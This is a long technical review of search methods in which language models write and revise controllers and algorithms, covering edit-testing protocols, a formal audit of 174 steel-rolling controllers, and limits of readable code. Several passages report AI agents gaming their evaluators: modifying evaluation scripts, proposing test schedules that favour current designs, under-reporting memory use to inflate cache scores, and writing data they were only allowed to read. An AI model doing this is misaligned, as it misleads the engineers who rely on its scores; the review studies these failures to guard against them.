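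This is the average gain over the test environments $\mathcal T$, with more weight on environments similar to the algorithm's ideal one. Two environments are similar if a few standard algorithms get similar scores in them. The published pseudocode divides by the distance between environments instead of multiplying by their similarity, which would give different values, so anyone who reuses the measure should check the code first.

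Algorithms with similar starting scores can differ in potential. One rule for choosing video quality uses only the amount of video the player has stored, and a variant also uses the connection speed. Their starting scores were within 0.5% of each other, but after editing and tuning the variant was 4% better.

Jia and colleagues argue that algorithms also improve more when their logic is easy to understand. Their main example is Pitree, a decision tree copied from a neural network. In simulation, it started with the lowest score but gained little. On a real network it did not improve at all, but it had started there with the highest score, so it also had less room to improve. A language model modified the algorithms in these experiments, and nobody has checked how easily human engineers could improve them.

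### Revisions that make a program worse

Ahmed and colleagues' Atari search always revises the latest program, even if it has just played badly, and stores the best program separately. In 28% of the 360 episodes, the score fell by more than a quarter from the previous episode. None of the programs crashed. Later revisions sometimes replaced working logic with something worse, and Ahmed and colleagues warn that "excessive revision can also destroy useful structure". But each program played only one episode before the next revision, so some of these falls may be due to bad luck.

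The edit that turned the losing Pong controller into a winning one changed both the paddle's target and the tolerance around it. Testing each change in a separate program would show which of them mattered. The edit also left a comment about predicting the ball's position in about 10 ticks, but the constant next to it is 5.

A separate experiment on the game Flappy Bird shows when changing a controller's constants is enough to repair it. Ahmed and colleagues changed the game's physics in eight ways and tested the finished controllers without editing them. In the five cases where a controller failed, they kept the program and refitted only its constants. This restored full survival in three cases and helped somewhat in the other two. Refitting could not make up for reversed gravity because that change requires different logic.

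### A protocol for testing edits

An engineer who wants to know what each edit contributes could proceed as follows.

1. Freeze the evaluator. Fix the simulator, the scoring rule, the step budget and the starting states before the first edit, and keep them out of the language model's reach. Zhang and colleagues at first let an agent propose new test schedules during the search. They stopped because scores from different rounds were no longer comparable, and because the agent tended to propose schedules that favoured the current best designs. In early trials with fewer restrictions, agents even modified the evaluation scripts.

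2. Change one thing, and write down the expected effect before running the program. If two changes only make sense together, test the old program, each change alone and both together. Start each new edit from the best version so far, not from the latest.

3. Retune the old version as well as the new one, with the same number of trials. The difference between the two tuned scores estimates what the new structure adds. Design 340 was about 67 times faster than an untuned baseline at 1,810 variables in the original search, but only 25 times faster than a tuned baseline on new problems. After tuning, read the constants again, check that every threshold is still reachable and that lower limits lie below upper ones, and rename whatever no longer does what its name suggests.

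4. Repeat the comparison with several random seeds, for the tuning as well as the simulation. Within each comparison, use the same starting states for both versions, as Bosio and Mueller did when they edited the ball-in-cup program by hand. A useless edit still has a 1 in 32 chance of winning five comparisons out of five. In a lineage of 31 useless edits, about one would be expected to do so.

5. Test the result under conditions that played no part in the search or the tuning. The search for design 340 used problems built around a hidden solution. On random problems without one, at 640 variables, *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* gives a median of 123,702 steps for design 340 and 71,061 for the tuned baseline, so the baseline was faster. For a pendulum, the new conditions might include a longer rod, more friction and a noisier sensor. If the engineer changes the controller again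 after seeing these results, the next version needs new test conditions.

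## What did automated checks find in 174 steel-rolling controllers?

Siboni and colleagues used both proofs and tests under new conditions on controllers for hot steel rolling, and they checked 174 generated programs rather than one chosen example. A proof can cover every case within a stated range, including those nobody thought of, while a test can only catch a fault in the cases somebody runs. The researchers also found errors in the checking software.

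### The mill and the search

Hot rolling thins a slab of steel by sending it between two rolls several times, each called a pass. The heat keeps the steel soft and lets its crystal grains re-form after each pass, and grain size affects the steel's strength. A controller has to bring the steel to a target thickness, temperature and grain size without overloading the mill.

The controller chooses three numbers for each pass. The height reduction is the thickness to remove, up to 50 mm in steps of 0.1 mm. The interpass time is a wait of 1 to 120 seconds, during which the slab cools and its grains grow. The rolling speed has settings from 1 to 6. The controller bases these choices on ten inputs, including the state of the slab, the targets, and the force and torque on the rolls.

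It also receives an action mask, a list of the settings that are currently allowed. For a slab of thickness $h$, a target thickness $h^*$ and a mill that can remove at most $L$ per pass, the mask allows a height reduction $r$ only if

$$r \le \min(L,\; 0.7h,\; h-h^*).$$

The mask therefore rules out any reduction that exceeds the mill's limit, removes more than 70% of the slab's thickness or leaves the slab thinner than its target.

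The plant is a simulator built on PyRoll, an open-source rolling model that calculates forces, torques and changes in the steel's grains. Each job lasts at most 25 passes. The search consisted of 52 runs with 730 iterations in total, nearly all with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model. The reward is an average over eight rolling jobs, and the model also receives each objective's contribution to it. After several iterations without improvement, the model is prompted to try a radically different approach. In one published run, the reward rose from 23.5 to 33.8 within three iterations, fell to 16.6 when the model tried such an approach, and reached 38.0 four iterations later when it combined old and new ideas.

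The best controller from the 52 runs scores 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple controller the researchers wrote by hand. But on a grid of 81 jobs, it exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, while the hand-written one exceeded them 4 times. The reward combines all the objectives in one number, so better steel can offset an overload in the score. An engineer choosing between the two controllers would want to see the overloads separately.

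### Reading the best controller

The published excerpt of the best controller contains a rule for each of the three actions. The rule for height reduction depends on the grain size $g$ and its target $g^*$:

$$r = h\,(1-e^{-\varepsilon}), \qquad \varepsilon = \begin{cases} 0.8 & \text{if } g > 2g^* \\ 0.4 & \text{if } g^* < g \le 2g^* \\ 0.1 & \text{if } g \le g^* \end{cases}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the strain, which measures how much a pass deforms the steel. The three values correspond to removing about 55%, 33% and 9.5% of the thickness. A slab with coarse grains gets a heavy pass, and one whose grains are already fine enough gets a light one. This makes metallurgical sense, because heavy deformation of hot steel produces finer grains. The mask often limits the reduction. A coarse-grained slab 100 mm thick would otherwise be reduced by 55 mm, but many mills in the simulator allow only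 20 or 30 mm.

A proportional controller sets the waiting time. If the slab is no more than 25 kelvins above its target temperature, the program waits one second. Beyond that, the wait rises linearly from 5 seconds to 40 seconds at 150 kelvins above target. For a slab 75 kelvins above target, the wait is 19 seconds.

The controller rolls at speed 2 when the rolling force is above 70% of a 4-million-newton limit, at speed 6 when it is below 25%, and at speed 5 in between. Siboni and colleagues point out that an expert can compare each of these decisions with metallurgical principles and change a threshold before the controller goes into use.

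The excerpt also shows a possible cause of the overloads. The height rule does not use the force, and the speed rule uses a force that the mill has already measured. Before the first pass there is no measurement, so the simulator supplies a placeholder of −100 newtons. The speed rule treats this as a very low force and selects the highest speed. It is unknown whether this caused any of the 13 violations, but an engineer could find out by starting every job at speed 2 and recounting the violations.

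Another branch, which a comment labels "conservative", comes before the strain rule. If the thickness still to be removed is less than the largest reduction the mask allows, the branch removes half of it. The mask never allows a reduction larger than the thickness still to be removed, so the branch never runs.

Siboni and colleagues missed this at first. In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, they described the branch as a working part of the strategy that splits small reductions into two passes to avoid penalties for overloading the equipment. In the current version, from October, they identify it as dead. They had designed the task and the search, and the condition is a single comparison, but its label and plausible purpose still misled them. A reader has to remember how the mask works to notice the problem, and the excerpt does not include the mask.

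### Five layers of checks

Reading every program in this way would take too long, so Siboni and colleagues built an automated audit with five layers.

The first layer examines the syntax tree, the structure Python parses a program into before running it. Its 29 checks look for missing return statements, file access, possible divisions by zero, code that can never run, and similar faults. They can find problems that are easy to overlook in a long program. For example, one controller from the same run as the best one stored the state of a PID controller in a global variable. Such a program can respond differently to identical readings depending on what happened earlier, so a test that calls it once per state may miss some of its behaviour.

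Interval analysis, the second layer, replaces each input with its full range and carries the ranges through the arithmetic. The waiting time in the published excerpt is a good example:

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Slab temperature (K) | 800 | 1,523 |
| Target temperature (K) | 1,073 | 1,273 |
| Error: slab minus target | 800 − 1,273 = −473 | 1,523 − 1,073 = 450 |
| (Error − 25) / 125 | −3.98 | 3.4 |
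| The same, limited to between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait if the slab is too hot: 5 + 35 × the line above | 5 s | 40 s |
| Wait in either branch | 1 s | 40 s |

This proves, without running the program, that it can never output a wait time outside the permitted 1 to 120 seconds for any temperatures within these ranges.

The method treats every quantity as independent, so it can warn about values that never occur. For example, if the current thickness is between 5 and 110 mm and the target is between 5 and 15 mm, the method calculates that −10 to 105 mm remains to be removed. A slab is never thinner than its target in a normal job, but the method doesn't account for this.

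The third layer is a list of 11 specifications written by the researchers:

- Three safety properties require that a pass never takes the slab below its target thickness, never exceeds the mill's reduction limit and never has a negative height reduction.
- Three monotonicity properties require that a thicker slab gets a larger reduction, smaller grains get a longer wait and a higher force leads to a lower speed.
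- Three responsiveness properties require that each output changes with the inputs it should depend on.
- Two consistency properties require that the same input always gives the same output, and that a small change in the input does not make the output jump.

The monotonicity properties allow ties, so a controller that always rolls at the same speed satisfies the requirement about force. Only a responsiveness property would reveal that its speed doesn't depend on the force.

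The fourth layer tries to prove these properties with Z3, which de Moura describes in *Z3 API in Python* as a theorem prover developed at Microsoft Research. A translator turns the Python program into formulas, and Z3 searches for an input that violates the property. According to the slides *Programming Z3*, a search can end with an example, a proof that no example exists, or a timeout. Here, an example is a counterexample to the property, and a proof that none exists means the property holds for every input in the stated ranges. Industrial model checkers also search for violations, but usually over whole sequences of steps.

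Monotonicity needs an extra device because it compares two runs of the program. The translator makes two copies, $a$ and $b$, and gives them the same inputs except for the one under study. For the speed rule, Z3 would look for two forces such that

$$F_a > F_b \quad\text{and}\quad v(F_a) > v(F_b).$$

The rule in the excerpt is simple enough to check by hand. If copy $a$ rolls at speed 6, its force is below 1 million newtons. Copy $b$ has a lower force, so it also rolls at 6. If copy $a$ rolls at 5, its force is at most 2.8 million newtons, so copy $b$ rolls at 5 or 6. If copy $a$ rolls at 2, copy $b$ cannot roll slower, because 2 is the lowest speed in the rule. The excerpt therefore satisfies the property. The complete program calls helper functions that the translator cannot handle, so the audit leaves this property to testing.

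Property-based testing, the last layer, runs the actual program on 207 inputs and checks the remaining properties on each. Two hundred inputs are random, and the other seven are cases the researchers expected to cause trouble, such as a slab 0.1 mm above its target or the force placeholder of −100 newtons. The tests also check that the program doesn't crash and that it chooses a reduction the mask allows. If a property holds in all 200 random tests, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 1.5% of inputs drawn the same way. But a real mill's states don't occur at random, so a state that is rare in this sample could come up at the end of every job.

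### Results for the 174 controllers

The 174 controllers come from two pools, one from the 52 runs and the other from a separate search of 160 iterations that restarted itself on a fixed schedule. The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller. Its main results were as follows:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Three safety properties | Proved for all 174 |
| Thicker slab, larger or equal reduction | No proofs; 7% fail on the test inputs |
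| Smaller grains, longer or equal wait | Proved for 98; 76 left to testing |
| Higher force, lower or equal speed | Proved or refuted for 47; 127 left to testing |
| Speed changes with force or temperature | 53% show no change on the test inputs |
| Interval analysis of the height reduction | Unable to confirm the permitted range for 55% |
| Divisions protected against zero | 45% have at least one unprotected division |

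The most informative result for an engineer may be that 53% of the controllers never changed their rolling speed with force or temperature on the test inputs. A constant speed isn't necessarily a fault, and Siboni and colleagues rate the property as information only. But a reader might easily assume that a program that receives the force also uses it to protect the mill. The percentage isn't a reliable estimate for generated controllers in general, because programs from the same run inherit much of their code from each other.

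The checks found nothing more serious than a warning, and the number of warnings was only weakly related to how well a controller rolls steel. Controllers with a higher reward had slightly more warnings, with a rank correlation of 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Choosing the controller with the fewest warnings would therefore not give an engineer a better one, though a warning about an unprotected division can still be worth following up.

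### What the safety proofs cover

The safety proofs for all 174 controllers rely on the mask, which makes them much simpler than 174 separate proofs would be. The mask allows only reductions of at most $L$ and at most $h-h^*$, and the list of possible reductions starts at zero. These three facts are the safety properties. Siboni and colleagues use Z3 to show that every allowed action satisfies them, so the result holds however a controller chooses among those actions.

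The proof holds only if the controller chooses an allowed action. Property-based testing checked this condition on 207 inputs per controller. It was not proved because the code that picks the height reduction in all 174 controllers uses the mask as an array, which the translator cannot handle. The result still shows that an engineer can put these limits into a mask once and does not have to prove them again for each new program. A small piece of code between the controller and the mill that blocks any forbidden reduction would also remove the need for the 207 tests.

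The proofs also hold only when the program returns an answer. In later tests with unfamiliar jobs, some controllers crashed in five episodes because the mill's limit was 60 mm and they tried to read past the end of a list that stops at 50 mm. The audit had covered only limits between 20 and 50 mm.

None of the specifications requires the force or torque to stay below the mill's limit, so the best controller can satisfy all three safety properties and still overload the mill 13 times. Such a requirement would be harder to prove. The force depends on the steel's temperature, its grain structure and the rolls, so the proof would have to include a model of the plant, whereas the existing proofs need only the mask. The audit also tests measured forces only up to 4 million newtons, the limit written into the best controller, so it doesn't test how the controller responds to an overload.

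### The stall

The best controller did well on many of the unfamiliar jobs. On six jobs with mills that could remove only 10 to 15 mm per pass, it averaged 84.5, compared with 32.5 for the hand-written controller. But on six jobs with very thin targets of 2 to 4 mm, it averaged −17.2, while the hand-written controller averaged 33.1. Siboni and colleagues traced the poor result to a stall.

In one example, the slab is 5.400015 mm thick and the target is 2 mm, so 3.400015 mm must still be removed. The controller has a finishing branch that removes all of this in one pass if the mask allows it. The mask works in steps of 0.1 mm, and the largest reduction it allows is 3.4 mm. The required reduction exceeds that limit by 0.000015 mm (15 nanometres), far less than a mill could measure, so the program skips the finishing branch.

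The strain rule takes over. The reported request matches a strain of 0.1, the value for a slab whose grains are already fine enough:

$$5.400015 \times (1-e^{-0.1}) \approx 0.51\ \text{mm}.$$

The program rounds this to 0.5 mm. The simulated mill ignores any reduction below 1 mm, so the slab stays at 5.400015 mm. Because the thickness hasn't changed, the controller requests the same reduction at every step until the job runs out of passes.

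Each of these requests is safe by the audit's definition, because a reduction of 0.5 mm does not take the slab below its target, is within the mill's limit and is not negative. A controller that always requested zero reduction would also satisfy all three properties. The search reward did not reveal the stall either, because the stall did not occur in the jobs used for scoring.

The same thing can also happen with targets from 5 to 15 mm, the only range the audit covers. Siboni and colleagues report that with a target of 5 mm and a mill limit of 20 mm, the controller requests 2.0 mm for a slab of 7.00 mm and 0.7 mm for one of 7.05 mm. The second slab is 0.05 mm too thick for the finishing branch, so it gets a request that the mill ignores. Whether a normal job ever produces a slab of 7.05 mm depends on the passes before it.

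This example also violates the requirement that a thicker slab get an equal or larger reduction, and the continuity property is meant to rule out jumps like the drop from 2.0 to 0.7 mm. An engineer who saw the drop might well investigate and discover the stall. However, a violation of either property counts only as a warning, and the random tests would reveal the drop only if they included a suitable pair of thicknesses.

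### A requirement for progress

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved that every property of a program's execution combines a safety property with a liveness property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, which in a rolling mill means that the slab reaches its target. The 11 specifications include no such requirement.

Siboni and colleagues propose one that fits on a line:

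$$\text{if } h-h^* \ge 1\ \text{mm and the mask allows 1 mm, then } r \ge 1\ \text{mm}.$$

The stalled controller breaks this rule because it requests 0.5 mm when 3.4 mm remains and the mask allows more than 1 mm. The rule is technically a safety property, since a single request can violate it. It produces progress because the mill carries out every request of at least 1 mm, so each pass brings the slab at least 1 mm closer to its target. Since the slab has a finite thickness, these passes can't continue forever.

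A controller that satisfies the rule can still take too long. If it removed 1 mm per pass, it would need 105 passes to take a slab from 110 to 5 mm, and a job allows 25. The rule also places no requirement on a slab with less than 1 mm left to remove. The mask blocks a larger reduction and a smaller one has no effect in the mill, so the slab cannot get any thinner. Whether that matters depends on how much extra thickness the customer will accept. An engineer who needs the job finished on time also has to specify the number of passes and the final tolerance.

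The rule could be added to the audit. Siboni and colleagues write that the simplified mask used for the safety properties would be enough to check it, but that mask allows a request of 0.5 mm, so a proof would need more. Z3 would have to follow how the controller chooses the height reduction, which the current translator cannot do for any of the 174 programs.

Testing is possible now, but 200 random inputs are too few. According to the excerpt, the best controller makes a request that is too small only if the slab is thinner than about 10 mm and its grains are no larger than the target. If all values are drawn independently from the audit's ranges, about one input in 6,200 meets these conditions and has at least 1 mm left to remove. Two hundred random inputs would have about a 3% chance of including such an input. A 95% chance would require about 18,500 inputs, which would take a few seconds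 at the speed reported for the existing audit.

A reader of the code could do better with a single test of a fine-grained 7.05 mm slab with a 5 mm target. The reader could see from the strain rule that light passes become very small on thin slabs, and from the comparison in the finishing branch how the program can reach that case. The reader would also need to know that the mill ignores reductions below 1 mm, a fact about the plant that isn't in the excerpt.

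Changing the finishing branch to accept a difference of up to 0.1 mm would keep the controller from stalling in both published cases and leave the slab at most 0.1 mm too thick. Siboni and colleagues tested another remedy that doesn't change the program. They selected four controllers, simulated each new job with all of them and used the one that did best. On the thin targets, this raised the average from −17.2 to 49.1. The method avoids stalls that the simulator can predict, but a controller could still stall if a real slab ended a pass slightly thicker than predicted.

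### Errors in the audit tool

Running the audit on all 174 controllers also revealed five defects in the audit itself, which Siboni and colleagues fixed before producing their final results. Two of the defects caused false alarms about 22 controllers that were behaving correctly. First, the testing software's masks, which mark the allowed waiting times and speeds, were one entry too short. Eleven controllers tried to read the missing last entry, so the audit reported that they violated the safety specifications. Second, the masks allowed a waiting time and a speed of zero, which the real simulator forbids. Another 11 controllers choose the lowest allowed setting, so the audit reported their outputs as out of range.

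The interval analysis crashed on two controllers when converting an unlimited range to whole numbers, and the testing software crashed on the hand-written controller, which returns its height reduction as a decimal number. The most serious defect was harder to notice than these crashes because it produced proofs.

The translator sometimes met a line that it could not turn into a formula. In that case it kept the variable's earlier value and carried on. The following simplified program shows the effect:

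```
reduction = 0
reduction = choose_from_mask(mask, wanted)
return reduction
```

The translator could not handle the second line, so it continued with the value from the first. Z3 then checked a program that always returns zero. That program meets the requirement that a thicker slab gets an equal or larger reduction, because every reduction is zero. The proof was correct for the translated program but did not apply to the original one. In a related error, the translator skipped an if-statement whose condition it could not translate, along with any return statement inside it.

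In this way the audit reported the thickness property as proved for 63 controllers and refuted for 45. The 63 included the best controller, even though the slabs of 7.00 and 7.05 mm are a counterexample for it. Some of the other 62 may satisfy the property, but the audit had not shown that they do. The corrected translator discards a variable's value when it cannot translate an assignment, and the audit now checks this property by testing for all 174 controllers.

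The proof about grain size had a different fault. It compared a fixed formula with itself and did not use the controller's waiting time, so it succeeded for all 174 controllers. After the correction, Z3 proves the property for 98 of them. The first version of the paper listed five proved specifications for the best controller, including those about thickness and grain size. The current version lists only the three safety properties.

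The earlier paper had already described a safeguard against false proofs for the case where the translator could handle only one side of an if-statement. The researchers found the remaining cases only when they audited the whole population of controllers. This is a good reason to run a checking tool on many programs, including ones nobody intends to use, before trusting its result on a program that matters.

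Two simple tests would probably have exposed both kinds of false proof earlier. First, an engineer can audit a controller known to break the rule, such as one that waits less when the grains are smaller. If the audit still proves the property, the specification is wrong. Second, the engineer can check the translator by running Z3's formulas and the Python program on the same inputs, a kind of comparison that would also have caught the sign error in the ball-in-cup formula. A translation that returned zero for every slab would have disagreed with the best controller on nearly all of them.

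## When does readable code fail to explain behaviour?

Siboni and colleagues traced the steel-rolling stall to a single comparison in the code, but only after a simulation had shown them that the controller stalls. The case for readable programs promises more than this. It rests on four claims:

1. The source code is the whole controller.
2. An engineer can read it.
3. Reading it shows what the controller will do.
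4. Knowing what the controller does shows why it succeeds.

If all of these claims hold, an engineer who has read a generated controller can explain its performance. Published examples support each claim for some programs and contradict it for others.

### Is the code the whole controller?

In most published controllers, the source code contains every rule that turns a reading into a command, but other software determines when the code runs, what input it receives and what happens to its output. An example from computer memory, although it involves no machine to control, shows how much this other software can affect behaviour.

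A cache keeps copies of data in fast memory, and when it is full, an eviction rule chooses which object to discard. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027), in *VULCAN*, used language models to write such rules. Each rule gives every object a score, and the cache discards the object with the lowest score. Apart from a multiplier, one sample rule is

$$\text{score} = \text{time of last use} - \text{current time}.$$

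An object that nobody has requested for a long time gets a large negative score and goes first, which makes sense.

Suppose users last requested object A at time 10 and object B at time 90, and the cache fills up at time 100. If the surrounding software calculates the scores at that moment, A gets 10 − 100 = −90 and B gets 90 − 100 = −10, so the cache discards A. In the caching experiments, however, the software saved time by recalculating an object's score only when the object arrived or somebody requested it. A's score is then 10 − 10 = 0, calculated at time 10, and B's is 90 − 90 = 0, calculated at time 90, so the scores no longer show which object was used more recently. Dwivedula and colleagues knew about this, and they instructed the model in the prompt to use the time of last use by itself, which gives 10 and 90. An engineer who sees only the rule can't tell when the surrounding software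 will calculate the scores.

A controller's behaviour also depends on timing. If a program uses the difference between two successive readings as its estimate of speed and multiplies it by a fixed gain, running the program half as often roughly doubles the damping. Rounding can matter as much. In the steel-rolling stall, a difference of 15 nanometres determined which branch ran.

Defenders of readable code can reply that an engineer can also read the code around a generated rule. This works well if the interface between the two is small and stays the same. In Dwivedula and colleagues' system, developers write the interface once for each task, and every generated rule has to fit it. The interfaces for the four tasks they studied were 62 to 104 lines long. A reviewer who knows the interface knows what each new rule can receive and return. Dwivedula and colleagues argue that this makes reviewing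 much easier, though they did not measure it with reviewers.

### How much can a reader keep track of?

*Scheduling That Speaks* limits its programs to a depth of four because large programs are hard for people to understand. But this limit can make the programs perform worse. The paper proves, under some assumptions about the problem, that the best available program can get closer to an ideal policy as the permitted depth increases.

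Even a program with two conditions can surprise a reader. One of the published programs, which came from a local search and not from a language model, schedules jobs that have to visit several machines in a set order. It calculates two scores:

$$\begin{aligned} s_1 &= 1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST \\ s_2 &= -1.11 - 0.24\,LD + 1.66\,AM + 1.35\,AO - 1.98\,JD + 1.46\,ST \end{aligned}$$

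If $s_1$ is positive, the job with the most work remaining goes first. Otherwise, if $s_2$ is positive, the job with the fewest operations left goes first. If neither is positive, the program picks the shortest next operation. All five inputs lie between 0 and 1. $AM$ and $AO$ are the shares of machines and operations that are available. The other three measure unevenness in the machines' loads ($LD$), the jobs' remaining times ($JD$) and the lengths of the remaining operations ($ST$).

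$JD$ has a coefficient of −1.98 in $s_2$, so a reader would expect uneven jobs to make the fewest-operations rule less likely. Suppose that $LD$ is 0.5, $AM$ is 0.9, $ST$ is 0.3 and $AO$ is 0.067. That value of $AO$ is typical of the start of a schedule with 15 jobs and 15 machines, when one operation of each job is available, or 15 out of 225. The following calculation shows what happens as $JD$ rises:

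| $JD$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Rule chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.59 | Most work remaining |
| 0.3 | −0.08 | 0.20 | Fewest operations left |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.20 | Shortest next operation |

Raising $JD$ from 0.1 to 0.3 switches the program to the fewest-operations rule because $JD$ also lowers $s_1$. A reader who looks only at the condition for that rule would expect the opposite effect.

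A reader can work through two conditions on paper. The first ball-in-cup program has ten comparisons, which could produce up to 1,024 combinations of results if the physics allowed all of them. Programmers usually deal with length by splitting a program into functions. This helps if a reader can understand each function separately, but it helps less when one input affects several conditions at once.

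### Does reading show what the controller will do?

Some controllers are so short that length is no obstacle. Shu, Chen and Li (2026), in *Numbers Beat Words*, studied two pumps that feed four connected water tanks. The aim is to control the water levels in the two lower tanks. Each pump follows the rule

$$u = u_{\mathrm{bias}} + K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt,$$

where $e$ is the difference between the desired and the actual level. The whole controller consists of two copies of this line, with four gains to choose.

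The test is difficult because one level must rise while the other falls, but the pipes connect each pump to both tanks. Each pump mainly affects the tank on the opposite side. One extra volt on the first pump eventually raises the level in that tank by 29 millimetres and in the other by 5. For the second pump, the figures are 24 and 8.

Shu and colleagues scored each controller by its tracking error plus 0.75 times total pump movement, so lower scores are better. Leaving the pumps alone scored 22.7. A standard procedure that tunes each loop separately produced a controller whose two lines of code each look reasonable to a reader, yet it scored 28.6. Its tracking error was slightly lower than with the pumps left alone, at 21.7, but the two loops worked against each other through the water and the pumps moved a great deal.

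Defenders can fairly reply that no control engineer would try to predict this from the two lines alone. As with the pendulum, an engineer would combine them with a model of the plant. Readable code makes that easier, but the prediction is only as good as the plant model.

### Does knowing what it does explain why it succeeds?

Shu and colleagues also asked a language model, Qwen3-14B, to choose the four gains. Given a description of how the pumps affect the levels, it found controllers with an average cost of 16.9, which a numerical optimiser then lowered to 12.0. These controllers have a proportional gain of about 200 to 290 on one loop and about 10 on the other. Shu and colleagues' physical explanation is that one loop drives both levels through the coupling, while the other makes small corrections.

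The physical explanation fits the equations and may correctly describe how the lopsided controllers work. It doesn't explain what good control of these tanks requires, because a nearly balanced controller does better. Virtual reference feedback tuning, an older method that uses no language model, calculates gains from one recorded experiment. After the same numerical optimisation, its controllers had almost equal proportional gains of about 34 and 38 and scored only 11.1, where lower is better. An engineer who had studied only the lopsided controllers would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

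Shu and colleagues had also believed that the model worked out the lopsided structure from the description of the pumps. They tested this by deleting a sentence in the prompt that said one loop should dominate. The results did not change, which they took as confirmation.

A reviewer noticed that the prompt also contained an example of the reply format, with proportional gains of 200 and 8, a ratio of 25 to 1. Shu and colleagues replaced it with an example in which both gains were 50 and ran the search five more times. They withdrew the claim after the ratios fell from between 20 and 29 to between 1 and 4. The average cost also improved, from 16.9 to 13.9, so the original example had led the model towards a worse kind of controller.

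The description of the pumps was still of some use, since the cost rose to between 18.6 and 27.1 when the researchers replaced it with a bare table of numbers. The model had also supplied a short rationale with its proposals, but Shu and colleagues did not check whether these rationales gave the real reasons for the choice. Changing the prompt exposed the influence of the example, which reading the resulting controller could not have revealed.

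### A scientific record that did not explain the discovery

Some searches require the model to give its reasons at every step. In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), an agent had to write down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction, change the code, run it and then explain any difference between the prediction and the result. The task was to find recurring patterns in DNA, not to control a machine. The search produced an algorithm that was more accurate than STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times faster.

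The record of hypotheses looked like an explanation of this success. Smith then registered a plan for testing it and removed parts of the procedure, with ten runs for each version. The comparison also included single fresh attempts, in which the model wrote one program without any of the later rounds. The scores below measure how well the programs separate real DNA sequences from decoys, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

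| Method | Score on the search's own test |
|---|---|
| Full scientific procedure, 15 rounds | 0.794 |
| Procedure without predictions, 15 rounds | 0.843 |
| Best of 15 fresh attempts (expected) | 0.846 |
| Minimal prompt with the previous attempt, 15 rounds | 0.890 |

The full procedure did worse than asking the model 15 times and keeping the best program, and it used more than seven times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). This shows that the full procedure was not responsible for the discovery. The experiment can't show which parts of the procedure helped or hurt, because with ten runs per version, Smith could reliably detect only differences of about 0.063 or more between two versions.

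The predictions were also poor. Depending on the version, between 32% and 61% of the results fell within the range the agent had written down beforehand. Most of the misses were too optimistic, and the predictions did not improve as a run went on. An agent that understood why its changes worked should have done better. This suggests that engineers can easily test any search that records its reasons by comparing its predictions with the results before relying on its explanations.

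### When the evaluator is wrong

A rule can also score highly because the evaluator is faulty. Before they built their restricted system, Dwivedula and colleagues let a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, write complete cache-eviction rules, including the code that stores information about each object. They ran the search for fifty rounds and tested each rule on ten recorded workloads. The evaluator recorded improvements of 3% to 5.1% over first-in, first-out, which discards the oldest object.

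The researchers then inspected the rules by hand and found that all fifty under-reported their memory use. Suppose a cache has 1,000 bytes and each object takes up 60 bytes plus 40 for the rule's notes about it, so ten objects fit. If the rule reports only 15 bytes of notes, the simulator counts 75 bytes per object and lets in 13. The cache then holds more of what users request, and the score goes up even if the rule chooses no better than before. Dwivedula and colleagues attribute part of the measured improvement to this effect. Some of the rules also had memory-safety bugs, which can crash a program or corrupt its data. These rules passed because the tests ran only some of the paths through the code.

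This case supports reading the code, because the inspection found a fault that didn't show in the scores. But the reader has to know how the simulator uses the reported number, since in the rule itself it is only a small constant and doesn't look wrong.

Dwivedula and colleagues next tried a coding agent that could search the simulator's source code. None of its ten rules under-reported memory, and the improvements rose to between 36% and 47%. However, several rules changed data that the simulator only allows them to read. The second-best rule could also release the same memory twice, in a function that the tests never called.

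They responded by limiting the model to writing a short function that receives measurements and returns a number. The number is either a setting, such as how many servers to run, or a score for ranking candidates. Developers write the code that stores data, keeps track of memory and carries out the decision. If the function needs a running average or a percentile, it gets one from a library that people have to review only once.

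The function must be written in Anvil, a small programming language that Dwivedula and colleagues designed. Anvil has no pointers, arrays, memory allocation, recursion or unlimited loops. An Anvil program cannot release memory twice because the language has no way to release memory. Every valid program finishes without memory errors or leaks, provided the library functions it calls do too.

These restrictions do not reduce performance much. In a task of renting cheap but unreliable cloud computers, the restricted search saved 1.7 times as much money as an unrestricted one with the same budget. In a harder version with several regions, it saved about 7% less than the unrestricted search.

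However, Anvil cannot guarantee that the evaluator measures the right thing. Smith's search used a small test, and in one run a program optimised for this test did much worse on real DNA data that the search had not used. The real-data score rose from 0.816 at the start to 0.844 halfway through, then fell to 0.699. This can happen without a bug in the program, so a reader could follow every line of the final version and still not know that its test score was misleading.

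### Can language models tell when a simulator error matters?

Every simulator leaves something out, and most omissions don't change which design is best. Suppose a simulator ignores network delays and predicts response times of 100 milliseconds for design A and 110 for design B. If the network adds 20 milliseconds to both, A is still faster. But if A uses the network twice as much as B, so that the delay adds 40 milliseconds to A and 20 to B, then B is faster, at 130 milliseconds compared with 140 for A.

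Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, tested whether language models can distinguish these cases. They used a simulator of the computer systems that run language models and put one error into its code at a time. For each error, they built two problems in which the faulty simulator recommends the same design, but the recommendation is right in one and wrong in the other. A model that always accepts the simulator's recommendation therefore gets half the answers right, and so does one that notices the error but doesn't work out its consequences.

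The researchers tested 13 models on 29 pairs of problems, three times each. GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in a pair in 79 of its 87 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65, while every other model did so in fewer than half. In about a quarter of all answers that identified the error, the model still chose the wrong design. Even the two strongest models sometimes rejected a good recommendation because they had found an error that did not matter.

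Hwang and colleagues found some support for reading code. Two models given the simulator's code and settings, but none of its predictions or execution records, judged about as well as they did with everything, or better. Asking the models to review their choices was less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices but changed 10 correct ones to wrong ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 wrong.

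The correct answers come from the unaltered simulator, which is itself only a model of the real system. The experiment did not include human engineers, so it is unknown whether they would do better. For an engineer who uses a language model to review an evaluator, the practical lesson is to ask how each error changes the comparison between two controllers, as well as asking for a list of errors.

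### Names, comments and explanations

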